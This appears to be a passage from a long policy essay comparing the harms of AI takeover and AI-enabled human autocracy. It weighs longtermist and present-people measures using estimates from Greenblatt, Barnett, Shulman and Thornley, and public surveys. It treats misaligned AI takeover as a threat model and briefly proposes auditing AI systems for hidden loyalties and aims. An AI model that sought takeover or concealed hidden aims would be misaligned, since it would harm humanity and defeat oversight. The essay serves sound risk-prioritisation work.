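He also considered the preferences of most people, who seem to care little about extending life or reaching utopia before they die, but a great deal about avoiding the collapse of society. He thought their figure might be about three times that of longtermists, and probably less than ten times. They might also care about the absolute level of risk. If nobody could get it below 20%, they might never want anyone to build advanced AI.

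These figures measure how much a year's work reduces the risk. The risk that remains when people stop waiting is usually much larger than that reduction. The table shows the remaining risk for two rates of progress.

| View | Stop waiting when another year cuts the risk by | Remaining risk if each year's work removes a tenth of it | Remaining risk if each year's work halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
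| Longtermists | 0.01–0.1 points | 0.1–1% | 0.02–0.2% |
| Most people, at three times the longtermist figure | 0.03–0.3 points | 0.3–3% | 0.06–0.6% |
| Only people now alive count, with diminishing benefits | 1 point | 10% | 2% |

Barnett initially thought Greenblatt meant that longtermists should wait until the total risk was below 0.1%, which he called intolerable. He suggested about 10% instead, but said the decision should really depend on how much a delay would reduce the risk. After Greenblatt clarified his view, Barnett found it more reasonable but would still have stopped waiting sooner. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, Barnett's 10% for longtermists equals Greenblatt's figure for someone who counts only people now alive.

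Barnett's estimates of value explain some of the gap. Barnett values aligned AI at 100 points if it is built at once and misaligned AI at 15. A century of delay halves the value of aligned AI, which is a loss of about half a point a year if the decline is steady. Once the risk of misalignment is small, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by more than 0.5/85, or about 0.6 percentage points. This threshold is much closer to Greenblatt's figure for living people than to his figure for longtermists, because Barnett gives so much weight to present people and present values.

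Barnett also suspected that many effective altruists, perhaps most, would let 90% of humans die, for instance of ageing, if this reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point. On the cosmic measure, this is a good trade. In case A, it saves 0.8% of the future's value, and the deaths barely reduce that value as long as civilisation carries on. On the living-people measure, it is appalling, because it sacrifices 90% of people to save at most 1% on average. Barnett thought that anyone who accepted it was putting the human species above actual human lives. Greenblatt replied that he was concerned with how the far future's resources are used, not with the species.

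Greenblatt's figure for living people is plausible if we simply count deaths. At the rate of 170,000 a day that Bostrom uses, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of humanity. If aligned AI would have saved them all and an AI takeover would kill everyone, a year's delay saves lives overall when it cuts the chance of takeover by more than 0.8 percentage points. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, the delay has to cut the chance by about 1.6 points. This calculation treats a 90-year-old's death as equal to a child's and assumes that AI would bring its medical benefits immediately.

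Amodei now proposes much shorter delays. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. About 15 million people die in 90 days. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, a 90-day wait would need to reduce the probability of takeover by about 0.4 percentage points to save more lives than could be lost by waiting. Longtermists would accept the wait for a much smaller reduction. But developers might have to wait again before each new generation of AI, so the total delay could be several times longer.

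None of these stopping points accounts separately for human autocracy, although Greenblatt mentions China among the things that might change during a delay. Suppose each year of waiting also raises the chance of a worldwide autocracy by half a percentage point. With case A's losses, longtermists would need an extra 0.4 points of reduction in takeover risk to offset this, so their stopping point would rise from at most 0.1 to about 0.5. People who count only those now alive would need an extra 0.16 points, so theirs would rise from 1 to about 1.2. If Amodei is right that a pause would help authoritarian states, this should considerably shorten the delay longtermists favor. It should make little difference to people who count only those now alive, because they already have a strong reason not to wait long.

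### Which problem to work on next

Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as less important than AI takeover but more neglected. He also ranked them above AI-enabled terrorism. When the AXRP interviewer asked whether this was because coups would be worse or because they were more likely, Davidson gave both reasons. He said a coup could easily have permanent effects, whereas a biological weapon is unlikely to kill everyone. He added that many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI, while very few people want everyone dead.

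The point about permanent effects depends on valuing the long-term future. After a pandemic that killed 30% of humanity, civilisation might recover and settle the stars, with almost no loss on the cosmic measure. For people now alive, the pandemic would be worse than case A's autocracy, in which they lose 24% of their welfare. Someone who cares only about living people could still prioritise preventing coups, but only if they thought coups were more likely or more neglected, or expected a cruel ruler.

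Davidson also mentions harms that fit the living-people comparison better. Asked how bad coups are in general, he said they are unjust and often followed by bad government. He thought a coup in the United States would be especially bad because Americans have more to lose than people who are already badly governed. These ordinary political harms are his reasons for thinking a coup is bad, but he argues that it should rank above other disasters because of its permanence.

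In a May 2026 essay, Michelle Hutchinson asks why longtermists have shifted some of their attention from human extinction to extreme concentrations of human power. She drew three main explanations from talking to people. Alignment now looks more promising than some had expected, because AI systems understand fairly well what people want. AI is also improving slowly enough for some people to plan how to control it, but possibly too fast for governments to adapt. And the American government respects the separation of powers less than people had expected it to when AI became this important.

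All three are about how likely each danger is. None implies that autocracy would be worse than longtermists used to think, or AI takeover less bad. Hutchinson adds that more people now work on alignment, so an additional person may achieve less there. She also suspects that some of the shift happened for weaker reasons. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made the danger of ambitious people more vivid, and many allies outside the longtermist movement find concentrated power easier to believe in than extinction.

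Hutchinson's own doubt is whether preventing an autocracy would predictably improve the distant future. The effects of most attempts to change the distant future fade over centuries, but extinction is clearly permanent, so preventing it is an unusually reliable way to help. An autocracy might collapse, although AI could make it last by keeping the ruler alive. If she judged outcomes by the lives of people now alive, this problem would mostly disappear, because it would hardly matter whether a regime lasted a century or a million years.

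MacAskill argued in reply that AI safety is about who guides the future. If so, longtermists who turn their attention from AI takeover to human autocracy are still pursuing the same aim. He also estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled human power concentration. He saw part of the shift as correcting that imbalance.

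MacAskill reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit, a meeting held in February 2026. Respondents imagined that they were assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and ranked nine areas. Human power concentration came first, misaligned, power-seeking AI second, and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that those who chose to reply were probably not typical even of the people at the meeting.

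The survey shows where these people would add one more worker, not which outcome they think is worse. Suppose AI takeover and autocracy are equally likely, and each doubling of effort reduces either risk by the same amount. If ten times as many people work on takeover as on autocracy, one more person reduces risk ten times as much by working on autocracy. That is easily enough to put autocracy first in case A on either measure. In case B, takeover is 20 times as bad for living people, so it would still come first on that measure. But if a hundred times as many people work on takeover, autocracy comes first on that measure too.

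This calculation assumes that the extra person would do some good. 80,000 Hours warns that work against power concentration can backfire by prompting ambitious people to consider seizing power or by starting a scramble for it. It also warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. It therefore advises most people to keep the danger in mind for now rather than work on it directly, though it thinks people well placed to help should probably work on it.

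## Which measure should public decisions rest on?

People choosing a career or a charity can follow their own moral views, but a government spends other people's money and makes laws they have to obey, so it needs reasons that most of them could accept. That favours judging policies by what they do for people now alive, at least when deciding how much to spend on preventing disasters. The main objection is that a permanent autocracy would also rule people not yet born, who have no vote today.

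### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments should budget for catastrophes the way they already budget for safer roads, by estimating what citizens would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation uses $7 million as its lowest value for a life and $11.8 million as its main figure.

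Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

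Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes vaccine research, nuclear arms control and AI safety work. It would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect it to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A cut of 0.1 points would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest official value of a life. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, officials' main value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

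The AI part of the package might cost up to $10 billion. By the most cautious version of the calculation, that would be worth spending for a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People can support this spending without placing any value on the long-term future.

A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would go much further. Shulman and Thornley think it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, and train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Voters would soon remove such a government, so it would have a reason to stop them from voting. A strict policy of protecting the long-term future could therefore encourage autocracy.

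Shulman and Thornley also think the extra spending would achieve little, because cost-benefit analysis already supports the most effective measures and later ones partly duplicate them. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of destroying humanity's potential, so the overall risk is 1%. Halving either chance reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

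Shulman and Thornley do leave longtermists a modest role. Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would save hardly anyone now alive. Longtermists can try to persuade citizens to pay for these, and governments should fund them to the extent that citizens are willing. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year. They want longtermists to commit not to lobby, even in private, for more than citizens are willing to pay.

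One critic objected that people don't have to be longtermists to think it especially terrible for one generation to end humanity. They might feel they owe it to their ancestors to carry on what those ancestors began. The critic also thought that cost-benefit analysis may persuade civil servants but bores or repels many voters. Governments can still use it to decide how much to spend, even if politicians defend the spending in other terms.

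### How the calculation treats autocracy

Shulman and Thornley's calculation puts a price on deaths, which suits AI takeover much better than human autocracy. They treat Ord's 10% estimate as the chance that AI kills at least five billion people. Ord was estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, which it could do without killing anyone. The difference has little effect on the average death toll if Greenblatt is right that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, since five billion is about 56% of the nine billion people Shulman and Thornley assume.

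Under the cautious method, with Greenblatt's death toll, cutting the risk of AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $590 billion. The same cut in the risk of autocracy is worth about $100 billion if an autocrat would kill 8.5% of people on average, as in one of the invented examples above, and nothing if the autocrat would kill nobody.

Officials could also estimate what people would pay to keep their political freedom. Including this would raise the estimated harm of both outcomes, because survivors of an AI takeover would lose their freedom too. If people valued freedom a fifth as much as life, AI takeover would be about 2.2 times as bad as autocracy, instead of six times as bad. The two would be equally bad only if people valued their freedom as much as their lives.

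Discounting also favours preventing sudden deaths over preventing a long tyranny. At 3% a year, a harm a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as the same harm today, and at 7% for less than an eight-hundredth. If a regime did the same harm every year for a thousand years, the first century would make up about 95% of the discounted total at 3%.

National cost-benefit analysis usually also leaves out foreigners. If an autocrat treated Americans well and everyone else brutally, a calculation that counted only Americans would include almost none of the harm. Shulman and Thornley see a case for including people in other countries, and note that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon dioxide emissions.

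### People who cannot vote yet

Governments make decisions that affect people not yet born. This is usually tolerable because those people will be able to change the laws they inherit. A permanent autocracy would take away that power, so that excuse for leaving them out of today's decisions would not apply.

This objection applies even if people born under the autocracy would never have existed without it, because they could still complain that someone rules them without their consent. It requires a government only to protect the freedom of whoever is born, which is a much smaller task than filling the galaxies with as many people as possible.

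But consent can't be the only standard. If an AI takeover killed everyone, no future people would exist to be ruled without their consent, so a government concerned only with that consent would prefer extinction to a mild autocracy. Governments would do better to treat the lack of consent as an extra reason to avoid irreversible rule, alongside the deaths and suffering that cost-benefit analysis already counts.

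Governments give the future some weight. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence, a critic pointed out that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and set rules for nuclear waste that cover hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on benefits for people now alive, and often leave later generations with large debts. He thought that benefiting existing citizens came closer to what governments do than benefiting all possible future people equally.

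### What the public values

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people think extinction is uniquely bad. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked those participants which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second counted as finding extinction uniquely bad, since the last fifth of deaths would matter more to them than the first four-fifths.

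The table gives the percentage who chose the second difference. Other groups of participants read versions with changed details.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to preventing extinction (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
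| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long, wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to neglect the long-term consequences. The public's first reaction is therefore close to the comparison based on the survival of people now alive, but many people's answers change when someone mentions the future. Neither answer is clearly their real view. They may have overlooked the future until someone mentioned it, or they may have taken the mention as a sign of what the researchers consider important.

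The experiments also can't show whether people care about the cosmic endowment. In every version, extinction leaves nothing behind, whereas misaligned AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. Someone who found extinction uniquely bad might want humans in particular to continue and not care how well anyone used the galaxies.

More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that people value humanity's survival but rarely put it first. In surveys of 185 Americans and 143 people in China, nearly 70% of each group thought extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the others thought it neither good nor bad. When the question mentioned no other issue, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But when another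 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in a study of 1,000 Americans. They first asked some of them how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority, then asked the same about extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how people ranked extinction against other issues. In another study, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change priorities either.

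These results should temper Shulman and Thornley's hope that longtermists can persuade people to pay for the future. They cite the jump from 23% to 77% in the British experiment, but people can change a moral judgement without changing what they want the government to do. Coleman and colleagues did not closely examine how much participants cared about people now alive compared with future people, so the low ranking may have other causes, such as doubt that governments would spend the money well.

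Beliefs about AI fit the same pattern. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

#### AI takeover or dictatorship?

No survey seems to have asked people directly whether AI takeover or human dictatorship would be worse. The closest is a study of 403 Americans in October 2025, which Travis M. describes in *Study Report* for the Clearer Thinking website. Participants rated how much each of 16 possible problems with AI worried them. Use of AI for authoritarian control ranked third, concentration of power fifth, giving more and more control to AIs seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth.

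Respondents worried more about authoritarian control than about superintelligence, and the gap was larger than the statistical uncertainty, but this doesn't show that they think dictatorship would be worse. They may have worried about it more because it seemed more likely, especially as the longer description given to half of them mentioned surveillance that already happens in China. The longer description of superintelligence also mentioned that one person might use it to control the world, so it mixed the two outcomes.

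Other polls measure concern about each danger separately. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov poll in which 74% of Americans were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies and 37% that it could end the human race. But a powerful company is a much milder prospect than a worldwide autocracy. And in Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% were at least somewhat concerned about AI domination when the question didn't mention extinction.

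Experts' answers depend on how researchers define a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 AI experts, who each judged the risks they knew about. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% for centralised power and about 17% for misaligned AI, if nobody took further precautions. The scale counted a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. The survey therefore compares how likely each risk is to cross a threshold, but not how severe the harm would be beyond it.

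### Using both measures

A government that is unsure which measure is right could assign each a probability and choose the policy with the best average result, weighted by those probabilities. But if both measures count lives, the long-term one will almost entirely determine the average, because far more people could live in the future than are alive now.

The single Western AGI project in the earlier example would on balance save about 1.8% of living people's welfare but lose 0.8% of the long-term future's value. If the reachable universe has 10^21 stars and each could support ten billion people, that loss is equivalent to about 8 × 10^28 people at any one time, while the gain for living people is equivalent to about 150 million. Anyone who gave the cosmic measure more than about two chances in a billion trillion of being right would have to oppose the project, so their opinion about living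 people would hardly ever affect their decision.

Normalising the scales avoids this. If total loss counts as 100% on each measure, the project is worthwhile for anyone whose credence in the cosmic measure is below about 70%. But someone has to choose the end points, and that choice affects the result. Extending the cosmic scale to include a universe as bad as a free humanity's would be good doubles its length, so the 0.8% loss becomes 0.4%. The project is then worthwhile up to a credence of about 82%, although its effects are the same. Another method adjusts the scales so that each measure's scores vary equally across the available policies, but the result then depends on which policies are on the list.

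A longtermist could also object that normalising throws away the most important fact about the future, its size. That is a fair description, so a government that normalised would need to decide that no moral view should win simply because more is at stake under that view.

#### A moral parliament

A moral parliament gives each moral view a number of imaginary delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates then bargain and vote. A view gets no extra votes, however much is at stake according to it. Bostrom suggested that the person-affecting view in his paper on superintelligence might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". One critic thought it did not deserve a place there, comparing it to the outlook of someone who would kill other people to avoid dying. Another participant replied that some people sincerely consider person-affecting views the most altruistic, because those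 views put existing people ahead of creating new ones.

Bargaining could work well here because the two sides want different things. Delegates for living people might care most about how quickly everyone gets new medicine, which makes almost no difference to the long-term future. Delegates for the long-term future might want a ban on permanent claims to other star systems, which would matter little to most people now alive. Each side could give the other what it wanted while giving up little itself. If the delegates only voted, a bare majority could ignore everyone else.

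Someone still has to allocate the parliament's seats. Suppose a government gave the cosmic measure a share of seats equal to the share of people who find extinction uniquely bad. In the British results, that share is 23% with the basic question and 77% when the question describes a wonderful future. If these shares served as credences in the normalised calculation, where the dividing line is about 70%, the first would support building the single AGI project and the second would oppose it, so the decision would depend on how the survey question was worded. The American shares, 19% and 67%, would both support the project, the second only narrowly.

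#### Policies that do well on both

Governments don't need to decide how much weight to give each measure when a policy helps on both. Auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and aims could be one such policy. With the losses in case A, audits that cut the risks of AI takeover and autocracy by one percentage point each would save 1.4% of the long-term future's value and about 1% of living people's welfare. Shulman and Thornley's argument suggests that many such policies are still available, because governments have spent so little on preventing catastrophes.

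The single AGI project is worthwhile on only one of the two measures, but audits and other limits on whoever runs it could make it worthwhile on both. These limits would have to keep the rise in autocracy risk below about 6.7 percentage points, instead of 8. The government would then not need to decide how much weight to give the long-term future.
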